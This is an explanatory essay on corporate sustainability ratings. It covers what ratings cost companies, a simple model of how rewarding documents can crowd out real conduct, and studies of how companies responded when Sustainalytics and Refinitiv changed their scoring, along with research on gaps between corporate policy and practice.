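The best-known spending figures come from SustainAbility Institute by ERM, which surveyed 104 companies starting in September 2022. Publicly traded companies estimated that they spent an average of $220,000 to $480,000 a year on ratings, and private companies $210,000 to $425,000. The totals include payments to raters, employees' time, consultants and software. Three quarters of the companies estimated their costs at under $1 million. The averages cover all of a company's ratings work in a year, although Cyprus Mail's *Companies pay up to 500000 for sustainability ratings* (2023) opened by describing them as the price of "a sustainability rating".

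These are estimates by companies that chose to answer, and they come from a firm that sells sustainability consulting. They also do not separate the cost of paperwork from the cost of finding out what the company does. Still, the sums are modest for a large business. The companies in Slager and Gond's study had about 75,000 employees on average. At that size, $480,000 is a little over $6 per employee, so a better score does not have to bring in much money to cover the cost.

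In the 2022 survey, 95% of companies gave investor demand as a reason for dealing with raters, and 57% called it the main reason. By 2025, the share calling it the main reason had fallen to 46%, while the share naming customers had risen from 7% to 23%. Managers can also have a personal stake in ratings. Some respondents in 2025 said executives' pay depended partly on ratings, and some managers told Slager and Gond that keeping a good ranking was one of their formal performance goals.

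### How rewarding documents can reduce conduct

A manager with such a goal has to divide a limited staff between documents and conduct. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how rewarding one of a person's tasks also affects the effort that goes into the others. Their best-known example is a teacher who is paid according to test scores and so spends less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

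A small model in this tradition can be applied to a rating. Let d be the company's effort on documents, r its effort on conduct, and w the weight of documents in the score:

score = w·d + (1 − w)·r

Each point of the score is worth 10 to the company, and the effort costs:

cost = (d² + 4r²)/2 + d·r

The numbers are invented for illustration. The squares make each further unit of effort cost more than the last, and the 4 makes conduct more expensive than documents. The term d·r is there because both kinds of work need the same people, so doing more of one makes the other more expensive.

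The company keeps adding effort of each kind until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. Another unit of document work adds w to the score, which is worth 10w, and costs d + r. Another unit of conduct is worth 10(1 − w) and costs d + 4r. The best choice therefore satisfies two equations:

d + r = 10w

d + 4r = 10(1 − w)

Suppose first that documents count for a fifth of the score, so w = 0.2. The equations become d + r = 2 and d + 4r = 8. Subtracting the first from the second gives 3r = 6, so r = 2 and d = 0. The company puts all its effort into conduct and scores 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

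Suppose the rater now raises the weight of documents to 0.5. Both right-hand sides equal 5, so 3r = 0. The company chooses r = 0 and d = 5, and scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. Its score has risen by more than half, and it has stopped working on conduct. The score does not rise steadily between the two weights, and is only about 1.4 at w = 0.3, but conduct falls throughout as the weight of documents increases.

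Part of that fall occurs because raising the weight on documents lowers the weight on conduct. To remove that effect, suppose the company still earns 8 for each unit of conduct, as at the start, but 5 instead of 2 for each unit of documents. The equations are then d + r = 5 and d + 4r = 8, which give r = 1 and d = 4. Conduct falls by half even though the reward for it has not changed, because the staff are spending more of their time on documents.

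This result depends on the term d·r. Without it, conduct would stay at 2 no matter how much the rating rewarded documents. If writing a policy made good conduct easier, for instance because plants could follow a written metering procedure instead of working one out, the term would have the opposite sign, and rewarding documents would improve conduct. Paperwork may take time from the real work or make it easier, depending on the company, and the model cannot be used to determine which.

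Checking changes the calculation. Keep the weight at a half, and suppose the rater checks a fifth of the company's document claims and every claim it checks fails. The rater strikes each failed unit from the score, which costs the company 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the company loses a further 10 through a penalty or bad publicity. The expected loss on each unit of documents is 0.2 × (5 + 10) = 3. A unit that used to bring in 5 now brings in 2, while conduct still brings in 5:

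d + r = 2

d + 4r = 5

Subtracting gives 3r = 3, so r = 1 and d = 1. The score before deductions is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, down from 2.5. Anyone who followed only the score would think the company had got worse, though it is now doing some work on conduct and was doing none before.

The penalty has to be large because the rater checks so few claims. If failed claims kept their credit and the company faced only the penalty of 10, the expected loss would be 2 per unit, and the company would choose r = ⅔ and d = 2⅓. The example also makes the severe assumption that every checked claim fails. A company whose documents were all accurate would lose nothing, though in practice this depends on how well auditors can tell accurate documents from inaccurate ones.

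Even with checks, conduct reaches only half the level it had when documents counted for a fifth of the score. The model assumes that raters can measure conduct accurately, which they often cannot, so this result may not justify simply giving documents less weight. Holmström and Milgrom argued that when accurate measurement isn't possible, it can be better to weaken the reward than to tie it to whatever is easy to measure. By that reasoning, a board that ties its executives' bonuses to a rating made up largely of document items may get less of the conduct it wanted than one that pays them a fixed salary.

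## Do higher scores reflect better conduct?

A higher score usually means a company has more policies, targets and published figures than before. Researchers have found much less evidence that it also means fewer incidents or less pollution, at least within two or three years. Much of the evidence comes from how companies responded when two raters, Sustainalytics and Refinitiv (now LSEG), changed their scoring rules.

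### Why a rising score proves little by itself

Suppose the drinks maker's rating rises by ten points over five years while its plants cut the water they use per bottle by a tenth. The rating may have prompted the saving, but a new chief executive who cares about water might have ordered both the repairs that saved it and the policies that raised the rating. Or a drought might have forced every bottler in the region to use less water.

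The rater may also have become more generous. Average scores at Sustainalytics drifted upwards between 2009 and 2019, and Cornaggia and Cornaggia note that either looser standards or better conduct could explain the drift. They also cite a Bloomberg Businessweek review of 155 MSCI upgrades, which found that as many as half of the companies had moved up only because MSCI had adjusted its method.

Comparing companies with one another doesn't solve the problem. A large company can afford staff to write policies and answer questionnaires, and it also has more plants where something can go wrong. Companies with higher scores could therefore have more accidents even if ratings had no effect on anyone's behavior.

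Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by studying what happens after a rater changes its method. When a rater doubles the points for a water policy, for example, the reward changes before anything happens at the plants. If scores on that item then rise, researchers can check records that the company's sustainability department does not write, such as news reports, to see whether conduct improved too. This approach works best when the rater's decision is unrelated to what companies were already doing, which is not always the case.

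### When Sustainalytics changed its weights

Cornaggia and Cornaggia followed 300 companies in 38 industries from August 2009 to September 2019, which gave them nearly 1.8 million monthly scores on individual indicators. An indicator's weight for a company rose in about 27,700 cases and fell in 23,700.

A single company's record is too erratic to show much. In the month in 2011 when the water score jumped from 25 to 100, four other scores also rose. The weight rose on only two of those five indicators, stayed the same on two (including water), and fell on one.

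The model therefore allowed for each company's usual score on each indicator, for months in which a company improved on everything at once, and for months in which all companies improved on the same indicator. Neither a new chief executive at the drinks maker nor a general fashion for diverse boards could produce the result. The model measured whether a company gained on a particular indicator just when that indicator began to count for more in its own rating.

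Each extra percentage point of weight was associated with an average score increase of 0.90 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, in the same month. Cornaggia and Cornaggia describe this as about 14% of a typical change, because the standard deviation of month-to-month changes is 6.56 points. Most scores do not change in a given month, and those that do tend to jump, so the average probably reflects a few large gains. For example, if one company in 55 gained 50 points and the others gained nothing, the average would be about 0.9.

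A gain of 0.9 points on an indicator that makes up 2.5% of the total raises a company's overall rating by only about 0.02 points. The finding is evidence of how companies behave, but it gives no reason to think that changes in weights inflated ratings much.

The estimate is also rough, with a margin of error from just above zero to about 1.7 points. It was positive in ten of the 11 calendar years but statistically significant in only five, and it was not significant for governance indicators. The model also included the weights of the month before and the month after, and the three coefficients add up to only 0.08. Taken at face value, they suggest that most of the gain had disappeared once a new weight had been in place for a month. The coefficients are too imprecise to confirm this, but the study provides stronger evidence of an initial jump than of a lasting rise.

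Two further patterns suggest that the gains came from paperwork. Scores did not fall when weights fell, which makes sense if companies had added documents, since they have no reason to withdraw a policy when it counts for less. The effect was also largest and clearest for preparedness indicators, such as having a policy on money laundering or human rights. Performance indicators, such as staff turnover, are much harder to change within a month.

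The effect also tended to be larger at companies that earned more of their revenue in Europe, where customers and investors have cared about these subjects for longer. It was somewhat larger where funds with words such as "green" or "sustainable" in their names owned more of the shares, but this evidence is weak because such funds owned well under 1% of the average company.

### Did conduct follow?

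To test whether companies had changed their conduct, Cornaggia and Cornaggia split each score into the part predicted by the indicator's weight alone and the remainder. If the weight-driven part reflected better conduct, companies should have had less trouble when that part was high.

"Symbolic Compliance" measures conduct with data from RepRisk, a firm that collects news of incidents that harm companies' reputations. The weight-driven part of the scores did not predict fewer environmental, social or governance incidents over the next 12 months. Counting severe, novel or widely reported incidents more heavily did not change this result. The rest of the score predicted only one kind of incident, those that touched more than one of the three areas, and higher scores went with slightly more of them.

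For environmental indicators, the researchers also used US factories' reports on toxic chemicals, as King and Lenox did. They looked at seven measures, including chemicals released, recycled and treated, in the same year and one and two years later. They ran these tests once with all environmental indicators and once with performance indicators only, for 42 tests in total. The weight-driven part of the score was statistically significant at the 10% level in three tests, when chance alone would produce about four. The largest of the three effects was a fall of about 0.005 standard deviations in chemicals transferred off site after two years.

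These results are evidence against the idea that companies quickly improved on whatever Sustainalytics emphasized. They are less informative about the companies that gained points, because the weight-driven part depends only on the weight and is the same for a company that wrote a new policy and one that ignored the change. The outcomes are also much broader than the indicators. Sustainalytics applied about 20 environmental indicators to a company in a given month, and a real improvement on one of them, such as a better standard for suppliers, might barely affect the company's total environmental incidents or pounds of chemicals.

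### Other explanations for the jump

When Sustainalytics raised an indicator's weight, scores became more volatile, but Cornaggia and Cornaggia found that only increases became more likely. Sustainalytics may have changed how it scored the indicator at the same time. That could explain the volatility but not why decreases didn't also become more likely, because a new way of scoring should lower scores as often as it raises them.

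This reply does not address one version of the explanation, in which analysts may look more closely at an indicator before giving it more weight. They will more often find a policy they had missed than discover that a recorded policy does not exist, so scores would mostly rise even if no company did anything. The study cannot rule this out because it has no record of when companies wrote their policies.

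Sustainalytics also does not appear to have been trying to please the companies, because it dropped indicators on which they did well and added ones on which they did worse. Scores on the dropped indicators averaged 61.5 in their last month and had not declined beforehand, while scores on newly introduced indicators averaged 47.6.

Cornaggia and Cornaggia favour the explanation that companies influenced their scores when Sustainalytics sent them the draft for comment. Simon MacMahon, Sustainalytics' head of research, wrote that new information did not always change a rating but that some people inside companies "forcefully argue for their point of view". Influence at this stage would explain why scores moved in the same month as the weights, and why they moved most on items that a company can settle by sending a document. *Do Corporations Care about ESG Ratings?*, a shorter account of the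 study, describes this as companies "pressuring" raters. That word is stronger than the data allow, because the researchers had no record of the conversations and could not tell whether a company had bullied an analyst or pointed out an overlooked policy.

### A penalty for silence

In April 2020, Refinitiv made a much larger change. Until then, if a company had published nothing about a yes-or-no indicator, Refinitiv gave it the benefit of the doubt and awarded half marks. From then on, Refinitiv awarded zero.

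Kiesel and Schnitzler (2024), in *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?*, studied how the new rules affected the scores of 6,149 companies around the world. They compared scores downloaded in February 2020 with scores for the same companies and the same financial year downloaded that September, so the differences came from the new rules and not from anything the companies had done. The average score fell by 7.8 points out of 100, and 86% of companies scored lower. The changes ranged from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 10.

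For every 10 points a company lost from Refinitiv's change, its score later rose by about 2.6 points more than that of an otherwise similar company. Among companies that gained from the change, the size of the gain made no significant difference to later scores. The companies that lost points also improved their scores with S&P Global, which had not made the change but uses many of the same public documents, by a little over one point for every 10 lost.

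Much of the recovery came from paperwork. Among companies that lost more than 10 points, only about 40% had published a sustainability report before the change, compared with over 80% two years later. The share with a sustainability committee rose from under 40% to 60% by 2022. Refinitiv's scores were almost 10 points higher after a company began publishing a report, and about 7 points higher after it set up a committee. S&P Global's scores were almost 10 points higher after a company started answering its questionnaire. These are comparisons of the same company before and after, so other improvements made at the same time could account for part of the gains. The companies did not join the UN Global Compact in greater numbers, even though signing it also took little effort.

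Refinitiv's penalty does not fully explain the new reports, because many of the companies had begun to catch up before it existed. Kiesel and Schnitzler estimated how reporting grew each year depending on how many points a company would lose under the new rules. For every 10 points of eventual loss, the share of companies with a report had grown by an extra 4 percentage points by 2019, 8 by 2020 and 12 by 2023. A third of the catch-up therefore happened in financial years that ended before companies could respond to the change, and the pace in 2020 was about the same as the year before.

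The companies that lost points were also far from a random group. They lost points because they had published little, so they had the most room to publish more. Over 80% of the companies that gained from the new rules already had a report in 2018, so the share with a report could not have doubled, whatever Refinitiv did. Kiesel and Schnitzler suggest that Refinitiv may have been responding to companies starting to report more.

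Some signs point to a real effect. Companies that lost points showed no earlier improvement in their S&P Global scores, which started to rise faster only in 2020, and the earlier trend in committees was not statistically significant. But 2020 brought many other changes for companies and investors, and the study has no comparison group of similar companies that were not subject to the new rules.

### Who cut carbon?

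Kiesel and Schnitzler then compared the changes in scores with companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Companies that gained points under Refinitiv's new rules had direct emissions in 2018 that were about two thirds higher, relative to revenue, than those of companies that lost points. The new rules rewarded openness, which likely favored high emitters because oil companies and others under pressure over carbon had learned to report thoroughly years earlier.

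The same companies went on to make the largest cuts in emissions relative to revenue, though in 2022 they still emitted more per unit of revenue than the others had in 2018. The companies publishing their first reports in these years added the most paperwork but made smaller cuts.

This does not necessarily mean that the new reports were empty. A company that has just started to count its emissions may need several years to reduce them, while a heavy emitter has more it can cut cheaply. The cuts are also less certain than they look, because changes in total direct emissions did not differ significantly between the two groups, and an oil company's emissions relative to revenue can fall simply because the price of oil rises.

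### New policies or new conduct?

A doctoral thesis from Bocconi University in Milan offers a more favourable reading of the same change. Ferrantino (2025), in *Essays on ESG and Alliances*, devotes a chapter, written with three co-authors, to how American companies responded between 2017 and 2021. The chapter starts from Refinitiv's formula, which ranks a company against others in its industry on each indicator:

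score = (companies with a lower value + half of those with the same value) ÷ all companies with a value

In an industry where 20 of 100 companies have a water policy, a company with one scores (80 + 10) ÷ 100 = 0.90 under either set of rules. A company without one scores 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40 under the old rules, so adopting a policy adds about 0.50 to its score. Under the new rules it scores zero, so a policy adds 0.90. If 90 of the 100 companies have the policy, it adds only 0.55 under the new rules. The new rules therefore gave companies the most reason to adopt policies that few of their rivals had.

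Refinitiv said it wanted to encourage disclosure. But Ferrantino points out that it had always given a company that openly answered "no" the same score as one that said nothing, and it continued to do so. The drinks maker therefore earns points if it says it has a water policy, but none for admitting that it doesn't.

Refinitiv also began adding up a company's scores on the figures the company published, such as injury rates and emissions, instead of averaging them. Suppose one company publishes a single good figure that scores 0.9, while a second publishes the same good figure and two poor ones that score 0.3 and 0.2. Averaging puts the first company ahead, with 0.9 to the second's 0.47 or so, while adding puts the second ahead, with 1.4 to 0.9. The change removed a reward for hiding bad results, which helps investors even if the results do not improve.

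Ferrantino found that after the change, companies answered "yes" more often and published more figures, especially on environmental and social matters. The response was stronger at companies where large institutions owned more of the shares. The chapter also compares companies that had the most to gain from the new rules with the rest. Companies missing many policies reported more policies in all three areas, but their scores on Bloomberg's separate measure of disclosure did not rise significantly, perhaps because it depends more on figures than on yes-or-no answers. Companies that had published few figures did improve on Bloomberg's measure.

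The thesis concludes that a rater's method can change companies' "real policy actions", where "real" means adopting a policy rather than merely disclosing something. A rater would still count the policy as preparedness, and the chapter's main measures do not record whether anyone carried it out. Some of the new answers may not even reflect new policies. Refinitiv recorded a "yes" only if it could find the policy publicly, so a company that posted an old internal document would appear to have just adopted one.

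Ferrantino largely agrees with Kiesel and Schnitzler that companies adopted and published more, but they differ on how much of this Refinitiv caused. Comparing the most affected companies with the rest measures that effect correctly only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the new rules, and in the worldwide data they were already moving apart in 2019. American companies may have behaved differently, but part of the rise that Ferrantino attributes to the rules could have happened anyway.

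### Apparent and real performance

Other researchers have separated scores into what companies say and what they do. *What you see is not what you get* (Kathan, Utz and colleagues, 2025) studies 848 large European companies from 2015 to 2023. Its measure of apparent environmental performance covers items such as targets for cutting emissions, water and energy policies, and environmental partnerships. Its measure of real performance combines greenhouse gas emissions relative to revenue with counts of reported incidents, such as damage to landscapes and problems at suppliers.

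Companies with higher LSEG scores did better on apparent performance and slightly worse on real performance. The correlations were 0.57 and −0.26, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and −1 is a perfect opposite. The correlations with Bloomberg's scores were weaker, at 0.38 and −0.18. Between 2015 and 2023, average apparent performance rose by about 40% while real performance stayed roughly level.

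Some of this comes from how the researchers built the measures. They took the items in apparent performance from LSEG's own database, so a strong correlation with LSEG's score is partly built in. In real performance, incident counts carry much more weight than emissions, and the researchers did not adjust the counts for company size. A company with 200 factories will tend to have more incidents than one with two, and also a higher score. The negative correlation may therefore reflect size more than conduct. It is also weak, since LSEG's score accounts for only about 7% of the differences in real performance.

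Kathan and colleagues also searched the web, campaigners' sites and social media for accusations of greenwashing and kept 417 cases. About 17% of company-years in the top quarter of LSEG scores had a case (246), compared with under 2% in the bottom quarter (23). Size again explains part of the gap, because journalists and campaigners watch large companies more closely. High scorers also make more environmental claims that they can be accused of exaggerating. Even so, an investor who bought only highly rated companies to avoid greenwashing accusations would have ended up with more of them.

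### Promises that take years to keep

Bams and van der Kroft (2026), in *Tilting the wrong firms?*, take the view that a high score could indicate little about a company's conduct today and still indicate something about its conduct in ten years. Using LSEG's data on 9,130 companies in 77 countries from 2003 to 2022, they built a score for aspirations from reports, policies, procedures and targets, and a score for performance from outcomes and controversies. They then compared both with ratings from MSCI, Sustainalytics, S&P and FTSE. The ratings followed aspirations closely but were only weakly related to performance. This agrees with Ferro and colleagues' estimate that most of LSEG's score rested on aspirational items, and extends the point to other raters.

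Investors who had signed the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment also responded to companies' aspirations, increasing their holdings by about 4.5% when a company's aspirations rose by one standard deviation. They did not respond to changes in performance. Shareholders in the 1980s similarly rewarded companies for pay plans that went unused. Bams and van der Kroft interpret the signatories' behavior more favorably, as a sign that many investors back companies at the start of a transition.

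Their main evidence for that reading is that companies with higher aspirations later tended to improve their performance in the same areas, over periods of up to 15 years. These companies carried out green investment plans about three times as fast as they met targets for cutting emissions. After these investors bought in, companies in transition also obtained more patents on technologies to limit climate change, and obtaining patents costs more than making promises.

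Bams and van der Kroft found that companies' promises also grew after investors arrived, and they argue that companies intent on greenwashing would have made their promises beforehand. That argument is weak, because a company has reason to keep making promises to retain its investors. The later improvements are stronger evidence, but they do not show that the promises caused them. A company that already planned to replace an old coal boiler may announce a target because it knows it can meet it.

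The long horizon also matters for the other studies. Cornaggia and Cornaggia followed toxic releases for two years at most, and Kiesel and Schnitzler had only a few years of data after Refinitiv's change. If a company can meet a target only when its old machines wear out, neither study ran long enough to capture the result. But a policy that a company wrote in the month its weight rose, and because of that rise, may be less likely to change what the company does than one that came from its own plans. No study has yet followed such policies for a decade.

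### What incident counts and emissions data can miss

Any claim that scores rose while conduct did not change depends on how well the researchers measured conduct. RepRisk records an incident only if someone reports it. A spill near a large city will probably make the news, but one at a remote supplier may not, and a well-known consumer brand will attract more coverage than a company that sells industrial valves. Some harms also involve no single event that a journalist could describe. The drinks maker's wells, for example, could lower the water table a little each year.

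Incident counts can also miss improvement, because a company with no incidents cannot have fewer. In Cornaggia and Cornaggia's data, at least half of the 12-month counts of environmental incidents were zero, and the same was true of social incidents. Ratings may also contain information that a test on a single rater misses. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite Serafeim and Yoon, who found that the average of several raters' scores predicted later ESG news, though a single rater's scores did not always do so.

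The data on toxic chemicals depend less on publicity, but they cover only certain chemicals at American sites, not bribery, wages or water use. A few heavy polluters also dominate the data. In Cornaggia and Cornaggia's sample, average releases were about 950,000 pounds a year, while the median was about 3,400. The figures are in pounds and are not weighted for danger, as King and Lenox's are, so they do not show when a factory switches from a very toxic chemical to a milder one.

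Emissions data can also make a company look better than it is. If the drinks maker sells its dirtiest plant to a rival, its own emissions fall, but the plant may go on polluting under its new owner. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite Duchin, Gao and Xu, who found that companies had sold polluting plants without reducing overall pollution.

Precautions against rare disasters are the hardest to judge from either kind of record. Suppose a chemical company spends heavily on safety and cuts its yearly chance of a major explosion from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100. It will most likely have no explosion in the ten years before the change and none in the ten years after. A rival that wrote a safety policy and did nothing else would probably have no explosion in those twenty years either.

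## Can a company fall short without intending to?

A company can fall short of its policies without anyone at the top planning it. Its units may each interpret a policy in their own way until practice no longer matches it, or the whole company may carry out a policy faithfully and still not achieve its purpose. The studies of pay plans and share buybacks suggested a more deliberate failure, where a powerful chief executive adopts a policy and then leaves it unused. That explanation works best where one person can decide whether the company acts. It fits the drinks maker less well, because no single executive there controls whether the staff of forty plants read their water meters.

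### Seventeen companies with nearly the same documents

Crilly and colleagues chose their 17 multinationals from seven industries and grouped them in twos and threes. The companies in each group were similar in size and international reach but differed in how well they carried out their social and environmental policies. Between late 2005 and early 2007, the researchers interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, mostly from campaign groups and community organizations.

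The companies' formal commitments hardly differed. All 17 mentioned benefits to society in their mission statements, published a code of ethics, and followed a common reporting standard at least in part. Sixteen had signed the UN Global Compact, and the one that hadn't was among the best at carrying out its policies. The companies differed in whether they set themselves targets, judged their managers by them, and took them into account in their investments and daily operations. By these tests, seven companies carried out their policies consistently, five did so partly, and five did little to carry them out.

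The researchers looked for combinations of four conditions that might explain the differences. Two were about the industry: how easily a company could hide its practice, and whether outsiders agreed on what companies owed society. The other two were about the company's executives: whether they agreed among themselves on that same question, and whether they saw responsible conduct mainly as a business opportunity or as a way to cut risks and costs.

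To measure how easily companies could avoid scrutiny, the researchers asked outsiders to score them and compared those scores with ratings from Innovest, a rating agency. The outsiders gave overly high scores to banks and food companies, whose reports contained few figures. They were best informed about chemical and technology companies.

### Facades and muddles

Three companies, in food, mining and energy, matched the description of a planned facade. They worked in industries where hiding was fairly easy, and their executives saw responsible conduct mainly as protection against risk. All three ran their social responsibility work from a communications or corporate relations department. An executive at the food company said it had won awards for its reputation but needed to change its behaviour. Not everyone in these companies took part in the pretence. The mining company's head of compliance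 wanted colleagues to pay more attention to safety and the environment, but found that these concerns were "out of scope" because only financial results counted.

Three others, two technology companies and a chemical maker, fell short in a different way. Practice in these industries was comparatively easy for outsiders to see, so a facade would have been hard to keep up. But outsiders disagreed about what the companies should do, as did the executives, and the companies left much to their regions and business units. At the chemical maker, the executive in charge wanted one standard everywhere, but the central department mainly wrote reports. At one technology company, a regional head withdrew from a project with an education ministry, citing a lack of local acceptance.

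The regional head presumably knew what that decision meant, but Crilly and colleagues use "unintended" to mean that the company's leaders did not intend the gap. Local managers may have chosen their own part in it.

Outsiders noticed different things in the two groups. A critic of the mining company complained that it made a great fuss about a few small good deeds. People who dealt with the technology companies said they were inconsistent. One said that everything at one company depended on which manager you met. A member of an environmental group who had visited the other company's factories in China concluded that even head office did not know enough about conditions there. An analyst who read only the companies' policies would have missed all of this.

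A company that can hide its practice does not necessarily put up a facade. Another food company in the study could have hidden its practice just as easily, and its executives also disagreed about what it owed society. But they thought responsible conduct would help them recruit staff and learn from suppliers. This gave them a reason to earn outsiders' trust, and the company carried out its policies.

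The study shows that both kinds of gap exist more convincingly than it explains them. Four present-or-absent conditions make 16 combinations, and the study covered only 17 companies, so each pattern rests on a few cases. The two patterns account for 58% of the decoupling on the method's own measure. Four of the ten companies that fell short fit neither pattern. At three of those, the executives largely agreed, so agreement does not guarantee that a company will avoid falling short. The fourth was a bank that had adopted its policy only in 2004, and its later ratings suggested improvement, so its gap looks more like honest delay.

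The researchers picked companies for contrast, so finding three facades and three muddles doesn't show that the two are equally common. The evidence on intent is also weaker than the evidence on practice. It consists largely of what executives were willing to admit and what outsiders suspected, and the companies had helped to identify those outsiders.

### When strict rules defeat their purpose

Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that having an inspector enforce one detailed rule for everyone can make the other kind of gap worse, even though it is the obvious remedy when units drift apart because each reads a policy differently. The argument concerns voluntary sustainability standards, such as the Fairtrade label, and other "opaque" fields, where people cannot easily see what companies do or work out what effect it has.

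Opacity makes compliance harder for three reasons. Many causes interact, so a well-meaning company may not know which of its actions matter. Practices vary from place to place, so a company that copies its neighbours may copy the wrong ones. Outsiders see little, so a company that would rather not spend the money can pretend to comply. Standard setters respond with precise rules that apply to everyone, rewards for following them, inspections, and training in a single set of best practices. Wijen expects these measures to lead more companies to do what the standard requires.

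The same features then hinder the goal. A rule precise enough for inspectors to check covers only one part of a complex problem and can shift the trouble elsewhere. A uniform rule will suit some places and not others. A company that has to follow the prescribed method cannot use a better one it has found.

Suppose a sustainability standard requires every farm that supplies the drinks maker with sugar to install drip irrigation. An inspector can confirm that the pipes are there. The pipes save a lot of water on a dry farm, but on a rain-fed farm they cost money and save none. The standard could instead require farmers to use water wisely. That would let the rain-fed farm spend its money on something useful, but it would also let a careless farm do nothing and claim to comply.

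Wijen's main real-world example is Fairtrade's ban on child labour. Small farmers told critics of the scheme that enforcing the ban could lower a family's income, and with it the children's chances of going to school. Wijen suggests that in very poor regions, a standard might work better if it limited children's hours and tasks and required employers to provide some schooling. Wijen also cites Fairtrade's requirement that small farmers join cooperatives, which was meant to give them bargaining power. According to the same critics, it gave traditional cocoa bosses more power in some places.

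These examples illustrate the argument but do not test it. Wijen collected no new data, and farmers who benefit from their children's work have an interest in opposing a ban. Compliance would also be much harder to check under a rule that allows some child labour than under one that allows none, which is the difficulty Wijen describes.

Wijen argues only that closing one gap tends to widen the other where effects are hard to see. A company can still have both gaps or neither. In athletics, which is fairly transparent, strict drug tests need not harm the goal of fair play. Even in opaque fields, standard setters can soften the conflict. They can work out a rule's side effects before imposing it, or keep a few universal principles and write separate rules for different settings. They can also choose and train members who share the standard's aims and so need fewer rules. Wijen admits it would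 be naive to expect such training to convert a company that joined purely for gain.

### A dispute over the word

Haack and Schoeneborn object to calling both gaps decoupling. A company that leaves a policy unused is protecting its reputation, and that protection ends once outsiders stop trusting it and start to check. If its method does not work, the company has a technical problem and needs a better method. They add that methods have no fixed goals to diverge from, because people often discover what they want to achieve only as they learn what they can do.

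The practical part of this objection is sound, because checking would expose an unused policy but would not repair one that doesn't work. Wijen (2015) replies in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory’s Mantra* that Meyer and Rowan themselves described formal structures that people mistake for rational means to desirable ends. Wijen also argues that theorists should help solve such problems as well as study what they mean to people. The two gaps look alike to someone reading a rating anyway, since a company with either one can score well.

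Haack and Schoeneborn also object that the trade-off leaves out how companies change over time. A company that makes a public promise may come to feel bound by it, so a policy adopted for show can become practice without strict enforcement. Wijen accepts that this can happen but doubts that it completely closes the gap between policy and practice. People will keep interpreting the same standard differently, and a company that joined to reach a market does not come to want costly pollution controls just because it often meets the people who wrote the standard. Both sides argue from theory and earlier studies and offer no new data, so the exchange does not settle how often companies come to act on their promises.

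### Following the rules and failing anyway

Research inside companies gives some support to Wijen's worry about uniform rules. In *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues (2024) compared two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company, using 81 interviews and 70 documents. They identified 13 projects that the companies had carried out and asked whether managers and the intended beneficiaries thought each had achieved its purpose.

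The worst failure was at a company given the pseudonym NorthMining. It partnered with the authorities in a developing country so that local people would share in the proceeds of a mine. The authorities were corrupt, and most of the tax money left the region. Residents occupied the mine, the government sent troops, and many people died. An inspector who checked the company's payments would have found them in order, and its head of legal affairs said that it had "obeyed all the laws" and "paid all the taxes".

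The tobacco company set up a foundation to end child labour on tobacco farms. According to outside researchers, it made much the same modest efforts everywhere, such as building schools, and a company manager conceded that the problem was hard. Nestlé had a similar experience with cocoa. It built a system to find and help child labourers, which included local training, but many years later the system had not substantially reduced child labour on the farms.

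SouthMining, the other mining company, did better with an HIV programme. It consulted the community and adjusted the programme to local concerns. Within three years, about 86% of its HIV-positive employees had registered, and nearly half of those had begun treatment. The researchers altered some published figures by up to 10% to keep the companies anonymous. The programme was also meant to improve health in the surrounding communities, but these figures cover only employees.

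Athanasopoulou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the companies learned. At SouthMining and the water utility, local managers found out what was happening around them, changed the programme, and learned from the result. The researchers call this experimental implementation. NorthMining and the tobacco company gathered information at headquarters and sent standard practices down to their sites. Thirteen of 44 interviewees at the first pair said lower-level managers played a critical part, compared with one of 36 at the second.

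Five of the seven projects at the experimental companies achieved their purpose, compared with one of six at the others. The difference is large but fragile. In three projects, including a scheme at SouthMining for reporting safety problems, managers reported success and beneficiaries did not. The researchers sided with the beneficiaries, reasoning that managers tend to be optimistic. If they had believed the managers in all three cases, the count would have been six of seven against three of six. They also had to take many of the beneficiaries' views from newspapers, campaign groups or the managers themselves. They had not asked directly about local knowledge, because they noticed its importance only after finishing the interviews.

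### Is it better to coordinate or to adapt?

The two interview studies seem to give opposite advice. Crilly and colleagues found gaps between policy and practice where units acted independently, while Athanasopoulou and colleagues found success where local managers were free to do so. The conflict comes partly from how each team defined success. Crilly and colleagues looked for policies that a company carried out consistently, so a company that varied its practice for good reasons could have looked like one that had lost control. Athanasopoulou and colleagues looked for results, whether or not the practice was uniform.

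A company can also agree on a purpose centrally and leave the method to its sites. One bank in the earlier study did roughly this. Its executives shared a view of what the bank was for, a single unit coordinated the work, and local committees adapted it to local needs. The drinks maker could require every plant to reduce the strain on local water supplies, but let one plant repair its pipes while another helped farmers upstream.

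Companies are harder to rate when their procedures vary by plant. An analyst can check from a desk whether forty plants follow the same procedure, but not whether each plant's own procedure suits local conditions. Athanasopoulou and colleagues therefore suggest asking a company who is allowed to change a local practice and what the company has learned from its failures.

### Judging a company that falls short

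A gap between policy and practice does not by itself show bad faith, and in a large company some gap is almost certain. Suppose each of the drinks maker's forty plants independently has a 95% chance of carrying out the metering policy properly. The chance that all forty do so is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. A critic who visited every plant would usually find at least one failure, and two on average, even if management was sincere. Independent failures would be very unlikely to add up to thirty, but even that many could come from a shared mistake, such as instructions that nobody could follow.

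Evidence of intent must come from what managers knew and what they did about it. If the drinks maker's executives heard that the meters were missing, refused to fund them, and kept advertising the policy, that counts against the company. Looking for failures themselves and correcting them would count in their favour. Placing the water team in the communications department is a weaker sign of intent, since an honest company might do that too.

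A company can also be to blame for its ignorance. A head office that publishes a worldwide policy has a duty to check whether its factories follow it, but Meyer and Rowan observed that managers often avoid collecting the figures they would need to find out. The harm is also no smaller when a company acts in good faith, as NorthMining's case shows.

The right remedy still depends on the cause. A fine gives a company that is hiding its practice a reason to stop. It is less effective when managers have contradictory instructions or don't know what happens at their sites. If the policy itself is the problem, fining the company for breaking it will only make the company follow a bad policy more carefully.

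## Can adoption for show turn into real change?

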